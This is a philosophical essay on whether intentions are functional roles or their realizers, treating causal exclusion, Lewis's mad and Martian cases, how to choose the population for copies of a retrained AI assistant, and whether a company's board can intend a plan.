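Brian McLaughlin raised this objection in 2006. Role functionalists hope to show that mental events are causes without identifying them with physical events. McLaughlin argued that there is considerable reason to think they cannot, and that if they cannot, their theory of mental events is untenable. He thought a role account of mental *dispositions* had some intuitive plausibility, and such an account may suit intentions. Ruth's decision on Monday was an event, and so was whatever happened in her brain at 7:10 on Tuesday. Her intention in between, while she slept, looks more like a disposition to leave when the time came. A role functionalist could identify the intention with that disposition and say that events in her brain caused her to leave. But then the intention itself did not cause her to leave, and we need another explanation of why it seems right to mention it.

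Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered an account they called program explanation. In their example, Fred's cough at a concert annoys the conductor. It is still informative to say that the conductor was annoyed because *someone* coughed, since Mary's or Harry's cough would have had the same result. In this way, a property can "program" for an effect without producing it, by ensuring that something will produce it. Likewise, Ruth's intention would ensure that she was in some brain state that would send her to the station, and N happened to be that state. In later work, Jackson and Pettit called such properties causally relevant but not efficacious. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, accepts the explanation but rejects the label "causally relevant" because it implies that the property plays a distinctively causal role. Role functionalists can therefore say that Ruth's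 intention explains the trip, but whether it causes the trip remains disputed.

### What would have made a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, concede less. They attack the third premise, on the ground that being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it. On their account a cause is something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

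- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

We assess these counterfactuals by looking at the situations most like the actual one. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else sees a crimson target. The crimson colour is enough to make it peck. But if the target had not been crimson, it would most likely have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. So the target's redness made the difference to whether the pigeon pecked.

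At 7:10, an exact pattern of neural firing, N₁, realizes Ruth's intention. Brains are noisy, and slight variants of that pattern, N₂, N₃ and so on, would have realized it equally well.

| Candidate cause | If it were present, would she leave for the station? | If it were absent, would she stay at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Her intention to catch the 7:40 | Yes | Yes. She would not have decided to travel, and would still be having breakfast |
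| The exact pattern N₁ | Yes | No. The nearest alternative is a variant such as N₂, and she would leave anyway |

Only the intention passes both tests, so the exclusion argument fails. In this case, the higher-level cause instead excludes the lower-level one, which List and Menzies call downwards exclusion.

One example comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict the target with 67.5% accuracy (chance is 12.5%). Many different sequences of firing give the same average, so a monkey's intention to reach for a particular target can have many realizers at the level of single neurons, any of which would have led to the same reach.

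Kim would answer that this is the wrong kind of causation. He meant production, in which a cause generates its effect, as when one billiard ball sets another moving. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made this notion clear, and that it should not be taken to mean mere sufficiency. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but does not cause it. I think their argument is stronger where attribution is concerned, because experimenters look for causes by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

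However, their argument gives role functionalism only limited support, because the verdict in the table depends on describing the brain state very finely. A realizer functionalist can identify the intention with a coarser state, such as an average firing pattern that N₁, N₂ and N₃ all share. If Ruth had lacked that shared state, she might well have lacked the intention and stayed at home, so the coarser state would pass both tests too. List and Menzies allow for this, since they prove that a mental property and its realizer can both make a difference in some systems, and they do not deny that some mental properties may be identical with neural ones. Whether a given system is like this is an empirical question.

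The answer also depends on which effect we ask about. Suppose Ruth steps out with her left foot first, and would have led with her right if her neurons had fired in any of the other patterns. Then N₁, not her intention, made the difference to which foot she used.

The test has two other limits as a criterion. First, List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause. If Ruth's husband would have dragged her to the station anyway, her intention fails the second condition, though she may still have gone because of it. Second, the climber's murderous thought meets both conditions, since her grip would have held without it, yet she doesn't let go intentionally. Making a difference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on an intention, and the test leaves open what the right kind of causal route from intention to action is.

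### Properties with effects built in

Beebee thinks a reply like this probably solves the exclusion problem. She then raises a different problem, which she calls the Causal Role Problem.

A doctor in a play by Molière explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The joke is that this power adds no cause beyond the chemistry. Yet it passes the difference-making test, since without a drug that causes sleep the patient would have stayed awake. Beebee gives another example, in which a "letter-maker" is anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat, Fang, wanders across her desk looking for affection and stands on the "k" key. Had Fang not been a letter-maker just then, no "k" would have appeared. But the paw on the key produced the "k", and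 adding Fang's being a letter-maker as another cause would be double-counting.

The role property seems to be in the same position. Having an intention to catch the train is, by definition, being in some state that typically sends people to the station, so it is hard to see how having that property could be what sent Ruth there.

The exclusion argument relies on a competition between the role property and N, which arises because different states could play the role. Beebee's problem comes from the definition itself, so it remains even if someone shows that the competition is harmless. The problem also does not require that the intention guarantee the trip. Some philosophers object that a property cannot cause an effect that it logically implies, but functionalists can answer that intentions only *typically* lead to action. Ruth could intend to go and then oversleep. Beebee grants this, and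 points out that Fang could equally have been a letter-maker without producing a "k".

Pettit replies that a functional role contains several conditions, so when we cite a functional state to explain one effect, we also say something about the others. If we say that Ruth left because she intended to, we imply that the state behind her departure also made her set the alarm and turn down breakfast. This makes the explanation more informative than the one about opium. It is less clear whether it makes the role property a cause, because departure is still part of the definition. A role functionalist could remove departure from the definition and define intentions by the other functions on Bratman's list. It would then be a discovery that states of this kind move people to act, but someone could intend to catch a train without any tendency to go and catch it.

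Realizer functionalism may not fully avoid the problem either. Some other brain state could have played the role that N plays, and then that state would have been the intention. So one can ask whether N caused Ruth to go to the station because it is the neural state it is or because it plays the intention role, and Beebee finds it hard to see how the answer could be "both". Lewis agreed, writing in 1986 that there are certainly pain events, but that they are only accidentally pains and are essentially something like firings of neurons. On this view, Ruth's intention did cause her trip, but not because it was an intention.

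Beebee does not find this alarming. Even if the role property causes nothing, the event in Ruth's brain still caused her to leave, and we can still correctly call it a mental event. We still learn something when we hear that she left because she meant to catch the 7:40, since this rules out that she left to meet her sister. We can also still influence people through their minds. In Beebee's example, Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. We can change the state of her brain by showing her the timetable, without knowing which state that is.

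### Different causes for people and machines

The realizer view also has a drawback when we compare a person with a machine. "She did it because she intended to" and "it did it because it intended to" name different causes unless one description covers both realizers.

Kim accepted this consequence. *Kim's Functionalism* (David 1997) explains that Kim believed in human pain and dog pain, each identical with a physical state, but not in pain in general. On his view, creatures of different kinds share only the *concept* of pain. Kim compared "pain" to "jade", which is one word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. David calls this a limited eliminativism because it eliminates the general mental states that many functionalists wanted to explain.

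If intentions are like jade, we can still make useful generalisations about them. Fatal accidents have little in common physically, but everyone who has one dies, because, as Beebee notes in another connection, that is what "fatal" means. Similarly, we could safely expect any machine with an intention to do what the role specification lists, such as looking for means and rejecting conflicting options. We could much less safely assume that anything else we know about human intentions applies to machines, for example that people often forget them when they are busy, just as we can't learn how hard nephrite is by testing jadeite. I consider this a minor drawback, and perhaps even a useful warning. Role functionalists face the same limit in practice, since two states that share a role may differ in every other way.

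### Attribution without a settled answer

The two sides agree that N helped cause Ruth to leave the house, but disagree about whether the role property did too. An investigator can therefore ask whether a state that plays the intention role caused an action, and whether it did so by guiding the agent, without first deciding which side is right. For example, the investigator could tell Ruth at 7:05 that the 7:40 train has been cancelled. If she was leaving to catch it, she will probably stay at home or look up another train. If she was leaving to meet her sister, she will go anyway. The investigator could also announce a new platform and see whether she walks to it.

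The unsettled dispute does affect stronger claims, such as the claim that Ruth and a machine acted from the same cause because both acted on an intention. This is true if role properties are causes, as List and Menzies's account allows, but false if only the realizers are causes and Ruth's and the machine's have nothing relevant in common. Finding that the machine has a state that plays the role of an intention, and that this state guided what it did, supports the weaker claim that the machine acted on an intention of its own.

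## Lewis's madman and Martian, applied to intentions

Role and realizer functionalists agree that Ruth has an intention, but in other cases they disagree about whether there is one. The best-known examples, which Lewis published in 1980, concern pain.

The first character is a madman. He is human and sometimes feels pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, rather than cuts or burns. Pain turns his mind to mathematics and helps him concentrate on it. Intense pain makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent pain or get rid of it. The second character is a Martian with no C-fibres. An injury inflates cavities in the Martian's feet, and this inflation has all the effects that pain has in us.

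Lewis wanted a theory on which both of them are in pain. A theory that defines pain by what a state does in the individual leaves out the madman, and a theory that equates pain with the human brain state leaves out the Martian. As *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* explains, Lewis combined the two theories:

- A state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, whenever a member of the population is in that state, it has the causes and effects that define pain.
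- An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the *appropriate* population.

The madman is in pain because he is in the state that usually plays the pain role in humans. The Martian is in pain because the cavities in his feet are inflated, which is the state that usually plays the pain role in Martians.

### A mad intention and a Martian one

Lewis did not write matching cases for intention, so the two that follow extend his theory. Suppose that N, the brain state that realizes Ruth's intention to catch the 7:40, plays the same role in nearly all humans.

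Otto is an exception. He goes into state N on Monday evening after peeling an orange, without having looked at a timetable or decided anything. He sets no alarm and agrees to meet a friend for breakfast. At 7:10 on Tuesday he glances at the clock and pours himself more coffee. If someone asked, he would say he had no plans to go anywhere. N only makes Otto hum and line up his pencils.

The Martian has no neurons. When it decides to catch the 7:40 train, a particular set of cavities in its feet inflates. This state, F, leads it to look up the platform, turn down breakfast and leave at 7:10, and it would go to a different platform if the train were moved there.

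| Does this individual intend to catch the train? | Role functionalism | Realizer view, human-only | Realizer view, by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, in N with its usual causes and effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Otto, in N with none of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Martian, in F with all of them | Yes | No | Yes |

The second column assumes, as the definition in Ruth's case did, that the state has to play its role in the individual concerned. The individual version of the realizer view gives the same three answers. But a role functionalist could instead consider the state's role in the population. An individual has the shared property that Lewis called being in a mental state if and only if it is in the state that occupies the role for its kind. If a role functionalist identifies having an intention with having this property, then Otto has an intention, and the second column matches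 the last. So the dispute about Otto is mainly about whether to classify a state by what it does in him or by what it does in most people, and both role and realizer functionalists can take either side.

### Is a mad intention possible?

The Martian case extends easily from pain to intention. The Martian plans and acts exactly as Ruth does, and few people would deny that it intends to catch the train just because the planning happens in its feet. Otto's case is much harder to accept.

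Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended the madman's case to belief and desire. He imagined a man called Karl who believes he is a fool and wants to be famous, although nobody would attribute these attitudes to him by studying him alone. Karl has them because he is in the two states that amount to this belief and this desire in most people. Lewis compared him to a faulty pocket calculator, a Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what the state does in them. A faulty 58C can be in the same state even if the state does something else there. Lewis thought we would rightly say that it, too, has that number in register 17.

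The comparison is persuasive partly because the 58C, unlike Otto, was designed by engineers, so its hardware state has an intended function.

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, tried to describe a mad belief in detail and concluded that there could be no such thing. His example is Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white, a belief caused by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, would not be surprised to see a purple one, and would not think of pearls if a friend wanted white jewellery. The supposed belief's only effects are that she flushes on her left side when she is on the telephone and says "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel holds that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white, because a belief has to play the role of a belief in the person who has it. He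 leaves open whether mad pain is conceivable.

One reason to treat pain differently is how it feels. Lewis held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, and his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) says that part of pain's role is to make people judge that they are in pain. We can therefore try to imagine being the madman, who hurts no matter what the pain makes him do. It is much less clear what to imagine in Otto's case. Ruth intends to catch her train even while she is asleep and feels nothing, so a feeling can't be what makes her state an intention.

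Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, would resist this contrast. They argue that mad beliefs are conceivable, since ordinary human irrationality shades into more extreme forms, and they think we know our beliefs partly from within, as feelings of conviction. They reject Lewis's argument that anyone with beliefs is minimally rational because the common-sense psychology that defines belief includes the assumption that people are at least a little rational. Lewis later applied this requirement to communities rather than to each individual. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels reply that whole communities of madmen could still have beliefs.

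A similar defence of Otto would need a feeling of resolve to play the same part in intention as conviction does in belief. If Otto feels resolved to catch the 7:40, it is strange that he sincerely denies having any plans. If he feels resolved about nothing in particular, his feeling isn't an intention to catch a train. It would be even harder to say that a whole species of Ottos intended to travel. Under Lewis's theory they would not have that intention, because N would not typically play the intention role in their species.

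In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis also allowed for a madman whose mental states have haywire connections to each other and to behaviour, but he added that at some point such stories stop making sense, because the states no longer qualify for their names. Schwitzgebel discusses less extreme cases, such as a deluded man who says he is getting married this evening but makes no preparations. Someone like this might sincerely announce an intention but do nothing else that goes with it, and it may be best to say neither that he has the intention nor that he lacks it.

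If Ruth wakes up paralysed on Tuesday, she may still intend for a moment to catch the train, and her intention may lead her to wonder how to reach the station. N still plays much of its usual causal role in her, so any functionalist can count it as an intention without looking at other people. Otto's N plays none of that role. A mad intention is therefore less plausible than a mad pain, and about as implausible as a mad belief.

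### Choosing the appropriate population

Everyone belongs to many populations. Otto is a human, a mammal and one of the few people in whom N causes humming. Lewis offered four considerations for choosing the population that counts for an individual X:

1. It is the human population, since the words for mental states are ours.
2. X belongs to it.
3. X is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

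For an ordinary human, all four criteria favour humanity. For the Martian, Lewis thought the last three favour Martians and outweigh the first. For the madman, the first, second and fourth favour humanity and outweigh the third. Lewis also considered a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate without the usual causes and effects. He was inclined to say that it is in pain, because it belongs to the Martian species and a species is a natural kind.

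Lewis gave no weights. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* points out that he also miscounted, if each consideration is worth about the same. Humanity is a natural kind whoever X is, so it always satisfies two of the four. There is also always some group made up of individuals who resemble X in the relevant way, and it satisfies two as well. For the mad Martian, the result is a tie:

| Population | Human | X belongs to it | X is unexceptional | Natural kind |
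|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Giving less weight to the first and third considerations breaks this tie in favour of Martians, but different cases require different rankings of those two. Suppose that humans are unusual within some larger biological group, in most of which N makes creatures hum. Humanity and the larger group are both natural kinds that include Otto, so he is placed among humans only if being human counts for more than being unexceptional. A robot, however, is compared with others of its design only if being unexceptional counts for more than being human. The robot belongs to that group and is unexceptional in it, but the group is not a natural kind, while humanity satisfies the first and fourth considerations.

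Lewis could accept some of this, because he never claimed that his considerations would settle hard cases. It may also be unreasonable to expect a fixed ranking of those considerations. But leaving the robot's case unsettled is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the theory to machines.

### When other people die

Schwitzgebel's second objection is that Lewis's theory makes a person's mental state depend on who else is in the population. Suppose a man is in a state that is pain in most people but plays the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's theory, he is in pain. If he killed everyone in whom the state works normally, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would become hunger without any change inside him. The same could happen if enough people like him were born.

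For intentions, the example would be a plague on another continent that kills nearly everyone except people like Otto. Otto intends to catch a train on Monday but no longer intends to on Tuesday, after the plague, even though his brain is in exactly the same state and he hasn't heard about the plague.

One reply is that the population includes many more people than those now alive. According to Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen*, Lewis included everyone who has lived or will live, and the people who would have existed if things had gone a little differently, so a plague doesn't remove anyone from the population. Elliott gives the same answer to Joseph Owens, who objected in 1986 that Mary, with her body unchanged, would be in pain in one community but not in another. If the population for both cases includes nearby possibilities, it need not change when her neighbours do.

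This makes sudden changes less likely, but what Otto intends still depends on other people. Lewis also restricted the reply in 1980, writing that the population should extend to other possibilities only so far as the actual majority remains unexceptional. If most humans throughout history were like Otto, N would not be an intention in him. Schwitzgebel also finds dependence on past events strange when those events have left no trace in the person.

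Lewis accepted, as a compromise, that a person's mental states depend partly on other people. In the postscript about Karl, he says that we want to allow for exceptional people whose mental states don't play their usual roles, and that we also want a person's mental states to be a matter of how that person is. He saw no acceptable way to satisfy both wishes fully. On his theory, N is a state of Otto's own brain, but whether it is an intention depends partly on what it does in other people. Lewis thought this dependence was limited, since most people are by definition not exceptional.

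Schwitzgebel sees three options, all of them bizarre: denying that mad pain is possible, denying that Martian pain is possible, or letting a creature's mental state depend on other creatures. Denying the mad case seems much less bizarre for intentions than for pain. Anyone who agrees that Otto does not intend to catch a train can judge each creature by what its states do in that creature. The Martian then still has its intention, and the plague does not affect anyone else's intentions.

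### Elliott's six mice

Elliott argues that Lewis's theory has a more general problem, which affects ordinary people as well as madmen. It comes from the phrase "with few exceptions", which limits the number of exceptions but leaves open who they are.

Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each, where each neuron is type a or type b. Mice have only two mental states, A and B, which typically lead to a-like and b-like behaviour. A mouse behaves in an a-like way if most of its neurons are type a. We want to know which mice are in state A, and a state can have one exception and still count as typically leading to its behaviour.

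| Mouse | Neurons | Behaviour | Obvious grouping | Alternative grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaaaa | a-like | A | A |
| 2 | aaaab | a-like | A | A |
| 3 | aaabb | a-like | A | B |
| 4 | aabbb | b-like | B | B |
| 5 | abbbb | b-like | B | B |
| 6 | bbbbb | b-like | B | A |

The alternative grouping treats mice 3 and 6 as mad. Two of its three A-mice still behave in an a-like way, and two of its three B-mice in a b-like way, so it satisfies the definition just as the obvious grouping does. The other mice can be swapped in similar ways. So every mouse is in A under one acceptable grouping and in B under another, and Lewis's theory implies that there is no fact about which state any of the mice is in.

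The same trick works on people. Suppose Ruth is in N and George, who is staying at home, is not. We can define a state N* that is like N except that it excludes Ruth's way of being in N and includes George's way of not being in N. Exchanging two people in a population of billions makes no noticeable difference to what is typical, so N* plays the intention role as well as N does. Ruth intends to catch the train if the intention is N, but George does instead if it is N*. Elliott concludes that, as it stands, the theory allows us to interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. The reply to Schwitzgebel makes this problem worse, because including possible people makes the population even larger.

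Elliott doesn't think functionalists should give up their theory over this, and considers two main repairs.

The first is to prefer the grouping with the fewest exceptions. This gives the right result for the mice and restores Ruth's intention. But it also makes mad states impossible, because we can always redefine the state to exclude the madman. Elliott considers this a serious drawback, since Lewis introduced populations to allow for such people. It would be serious for pain, but it is minor for intentions if Otto was never a convincing example.

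The second is to prefer natural states to gerrymandered ones. "Having mostly a-type neurons" is a more natural state than any that groups mouse 6 with mice 1 and 2, and N is more natural than N*. This still accommodates the madman, but it requires that human brains share natural states of the right kind. After an injury, a brain region that normally handles one sense can start processing another, and a strong preference for naturalness might imply that the rewired person doesn't really see. This repair also needs an account of what makes one state more natural than another, and Elliott is not optimistic about finding an objective one. Combining the two repairs would help with rewired brains but would not provide that account.

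Elliott also mentions the possibility that a state might count as an intention because its *function* is to produce certain effects, whether or not it usually produces them. This would suit the 58C and might also suit a program whose designers gave a state a specific function, but it is harder to apply to states that nobody designed.

### Which population does a machine belong to?

Lewis allowed for artificial intelligences with mental states, but he didn't say how to group such systems. His calculator example suggests grouping them by model. For a modern neural network, there are at least four candidate groups: exact copies of the same trained model, the wider family of models developers have made from it by further training, all systems of the same design, and a group that includes people.

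An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. Lewis discussed no such case, so the verdicts are inferred from his theory. Suppose a company trains a travel assistant and runs 10,000 copies of it. In these copies, a pattern of internal activity, C, typically follows a decision to buy a particular ticket. It makes the copy search for fares, reject bookings that clash, and buy the ticket when sales open. The company then trains the assistant further for a hotel chain and runs 20 copies of the new version. In this version, C instead occurs when a guest gives a name, and its only effect is to put dates in bold type. One of the 20 hotel copies is now in C. Does it intend to buy a ticket?

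| Population | What plays the intention role there | Does the hotel copy intend to buy a ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 hotel copies | Not C, which puts dates in bold | No |
| The family of 10,020 copies | C, with 0.2% of copies as exceptions | Yes |
| All systems of the same design, including many that other companies trained separately | Probably no single pattern, since separate training can give the same pattern different uses | Probably no |
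| The family together with all humans | N in nearly all members, C in a few | Depends on the definition |

The last row depends on a detail in Lewis's definition, which requires only that members *in* a given state usually behave in the right way. Members in C usually do, because only the 10,020 copies are ever in C, so C qualifies and the hotel copy has the intention. Elliott argues that the definition should also require that most members who behave in that way are in the state. Billions of people plan trips by means of N, so C would fail this second requirement unless one description covers both N and C.

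Lewis's four considerations don't settle which population to use. This copy is unexceptional among the hotel copies, which counts in favor of using them. The family resembles the 58C, and if it counts as a natural kind, that is a reason to use it instead. But the company changed the hotel version on purpose, so it is not a faulty travel assistant, and one could equally call it a new model. Humanity also remains a candidate, for the same reason that made the robot a difficult case.

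Schwitzgebel's objection is also less far-fetched for software than for people. Suppose the hotel chain orders 50,000 more copies. C now puts dates in bold in most of the family, so the copies in which it doesn't play the intention role are no longer rare exceptions. On this way of choosing the population, the first hotel copy has lost its intention, and the 10,000 travel assistants have lost theirs too, although they are still searching for fares and buying tickets. One could reply that the population includes copies that the company might have made, but it is hard to say how many of each version to include.

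The population version can also fail to attribute an intention to a system that plans. Suppose that in another retrained copy a different pattern, D, does everything C used to do. This copy finds fares, rejects clashing bookings and buys its ticket on time. If the appropriate population is the original family, the copy has no intention to buy a ticket, because it is not in C. A person whose brain had reorganised itself after an injury would be in the same position. Lewis could avoid both results by choosing a narrower population, and he allowed that if humans differed greatly in their hardware, Karl's kind might include only Karl and the ways he might have been. For a network greatly changed by extra training, the population version would then be almost the same as the individual one.

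Lewis says that attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the choice of population remains open, and he suggests two ways of talking about them. We can attribute only the attitudes common to all eligible interpretations, in which case we should not say that the hotel copy intends to buy a ticket. Or, more daringly, we can attribute every attitude included in any of them, in which case we should say that it does. The individual version needs neither convention, because an investigator who finds that C only changes the type in this copy can conclude that C is not an intention there without counting any other copies.

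## A company that adopts a plan

A company has no brain, yet people say that it intends to open a branch or leave a market, and its plans can outlast the people who made them. If companies do have intentions, something in them has to play the intention role. What most of the directors want doesn't always fit that role, even on a board of three, though it seems the obvious candidate.

### A plan that most directors oppose

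Ana, Ben and Chloe are the directors of a small bakery company. They agree that it should open a second shop if and only if there is enough demand and the company can afford it.

| | Enough demand? | Affordable? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each director's opinions are consistent, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Each director could hold any of four combinations of opinions about the two conditions, so the three directors have 4³ = 64 possible sets of opinions, 6 of which produce this inconsistency.

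In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls this problem the discursive dilemma, which generalises a paradox that legal theorists had found in court decisions. Pettit argues that any group with purposes will face the dilemma, and must deal with it by requiring the group as a whole to reason consistently. The bakery's board could reach either decision without any director changing their opinion. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the shop. If it votes on the two conditions and accepts whatever follows, it adopts the plan, although two of the three directors are against it.

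If the plan has a third condition, that the company can find staff, and each director doubts a different one of the three, then every condition passes 2–1 and the company adopts a plan that no director supports. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, formal results show that a rational group can't in general derive its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone. The members' attitudes may still determine the group's attitudes, but only when taken together across all the questions.

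Directors can also vote dishonestly. In the case with two conditions, Ben could block the shop by voting that there is too little demand, although he thinks there is plenty. Two of the three directors would then think the company's official view is false. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to vote dishonestly, and that treating the group as an agent then does not help us explain or predict what it does. To predict the vote, we should study Ben, but once the board has voted, its decision can guide the staff whether or not the votes were sincere.

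### Finding the realizer

Suppose everyone votes honestly on the two conditions, and the secretary writes in the minutes that the company will open a second shop by September. Over the next few months, the decision does all five of Bratman's jobs. The board stops debating whether to open. The manager looks for premises and a loan, and turns down a new delivery van because it would use up the money for the deposit. When a slightly better use for the money comes along, nobody reopens the question, since that would take a fresh vote. In August the manager signs a lease.

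The most plausible realizer of the company's intention is the board's decision, as people have recorded or remembered it, together with their readiness to act on it. The directors' opinions of the shop don't realize the intention, since most of the directors oppose the shop. The entry in the minutes is a better candidate, but it would have no effect if everyone ignored it, and the staff could carry on from memory if the minute book burned. The rules that make the board's decisions binding were in force before the vote and would have stayed in force if it had gone the other way, so they are more like the wiring of Ruth's brain than like N.

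An observer could test how much the written record guides the company. If someone secretly changed "September" to "November" in the minutes and all the preparations were then delayed by two months, the record would be part of what guides the company. If the preparations didn't change, people's memories would be guiding it instead.

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman gives an account of this sort. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that it rests on "social procedural rules". People have such a rule when they regularly follow a procedure for settling problems and also endorse it as a standard. If the procedure favours an action, and its output has "crystallised", the institution intends that action. A crystallised output is a web of attitudes and relations among people that lasts over time. It has to meet three conditions:

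- It is consistent with the institution's other outputs, or an authorised rule settles the conflict.
- It tends to shape later thought and action in the relevant ways.
- Any disagreement among members about the facts or the means is limited enough not to stop it working.

Not everyone has to endorse the procedure. In a review of the book, Roth (2023) describes a kernel of people who share the policy of following a rule and a penumbra of people who conform for other reasons. A baker who thinks the second shop is a mistake may still train its staff because she wants to keep her job.

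Bratman holds that the output counts as an intention because it plays the same role as a person's intention. Roth doubts that this is enough. Functional roles may distinguish one mental state from another within a mind, but a social arrangement with a similar role may still not be a mental state. A person's intention has a rich background of other mental states, and a company seems to have few of these. Bratman replies that the background exists but is spread across the people who take part.

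Even if that reply works, a person usually intends something for a reason, while a company may have no single reason. In Bratman's example, a medical supply company decides to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, others want to keep promises to donors, and the company never takes a stand on which reason is its own. Bratman accepts that institutions can have intentions without a single reason behind them.

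Brown objects that we need to know an institution's reasons to praise or blame it. Bratman allows a procedure to specify a further aim, but the stated aim may not be the real one. An oil company could resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta "to safeguard birdlife", and even check that the birds benefit, only because green investors are watching. This possibility leaves a serious gap in a theory of corporate responsibility, but it does not show that the company lacks the intention to reduce its activity, because none of the five jobs requires one coherent reason.

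Her objection about belief matters more here, because functionalists define intention and belief together, as the small theory of Ruth's intention did. Bratman says an institution believes a claim only if its acceptance of the claim is closely tied to evidence, and Brown argues that he can't explain what an institution's evidence is. A functionalist might use acceptance instead of belief, since acceptance only requires the company to use a claim as a premise. If the bakery accepts that rents are low on a street, the manager will look there, whatever led the company to accept it.

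### Whether there is a further agent

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) sets conditions for agency that do not mention intention separately. As List restates them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. He argues that some groups really are agents, starting from the social sciences, where economists treat firms as rational agents and some theorists of international relations treat countries that way. If we can't explain what these groups do without ascribing agency to them, we have a provisional reason to think they have it. The argument doesn't apply to a random collection of pedestrians, because calling the collection an agent doesn't help explain anything.

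The philosopher Kirk Ludwig resists this conclusion in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), which gives a deflationary account of talk about what corporations want and do. People who take such talk literally often point out that a corporation persists while the people who fill its positions change. Ludwig explains these positions as "status roles", which exist because people collectively accept them. Their holders carry them out through their own intentional actions. So when the bakery's manager signs the lease, the signature binds the company because people accept that whoever holds that post may sign for it. Roth notes that Ludwig also uses the idea of proxy agency, according to which all the members of an institution are agents of whatever it does.

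A functionalist can accept nearly all of this as a description of the realizer. Neurons carry out all the processing in Ruth's brain too, and she still has an intention. To rule out a corporate intention, a critic must show either that playing the role is not enough, as Roth suspects, or that nothing at the company level plays it. The board with three conditions makes the second option harder, since its plan guides everyone although nobody prefers it. But a follower of Ludwig could answer that each director still intends to go along with the result, and these individual intentions explain the rest.

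If the bakery has an intention, role functionalists will say that it and Ruth share the property of having a state that plays the role. On the individual version of the realizer view, the bakery's intention is its own arrangement of records and people, which is a different state from N. The same holds on the population version if such arrangements typically play the role in companies. On the human-only version, the bakery intends nothing unless one description covers both its arrangement and N.

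The exclusion argument also applies to the company's plan, with the manager's own intention to sign as the rival cause. By List and Menzies's test, the plan made the difference, because another manager would have signed too, but nobody would have signed if the board had rejected the shop.

### Interpretationism and the two committees

The main rival to functionalism about groups is interpretationism, which says that a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside it. The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. List and Pettit illustrate it with a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. If we assume that the robot wants the cylinders upright and believes one has fallen, we can predict that it will pick the cylinder up. Interpretationists hold that if enough such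 predictions succeed, the robot does have that desire and belief.

A standard objection is Christopher Peacocke's marionette, a human body with no brain that a computer on Mars controls by radio. We could predict its behaviour as well as any person's, but it seems to be only a puppet. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, offers a more everyday counterexample, which concerns the committees of a philosophy department. It runs as follows:

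1. Interpretationists may use only a group's outward behaviour. Strohmaier counts what a member does as outward behaviour of the group only if it engages with something outside the group. Discussion among the members is internal, like activity among neurons.
2. The department draws five names from an urn for each committee and puts them back each time. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five people. They are still two committees, because they have different duties.
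3. Whatever one committee outwardly does, the other does too. If the teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks in the lecture rooms as a prank, the same five people hide them on behalf of either committee. An interpretationist can still reply that the committees would say whose prank it was if someone asked.
4. Suppose, then, that each committee can dissolve itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin will decide. If it lands heads, each committee intends to end itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to end the other. It lands heads, and both committees cease to exist at once.
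5. Neither committee can now reveal what it intended. Nor did either have an earlier disposition to reveal it, because the coin had not yet landed. Their behaviour is the same as it would have been after tails.
6. Yet the five people know that each committee intended to end itself. So there is a fact about the committees' intentions that their outward behaviour does not determine.

Strohmaier thinks that this favours functionalism because functionalists can consider what happens within the meeting. Their definition of intention can't mention committee members, since it has to cover individual people too, but it might require the realizer to be causally connected to the agent's representation of itself. The members think of one decision as the teaching committee's and the other as the public engagement committee's, so this requirement would assign each intention to the right group. He grants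 that functionalists would need independent grounds for the requirement, so his proposal is incomplete.

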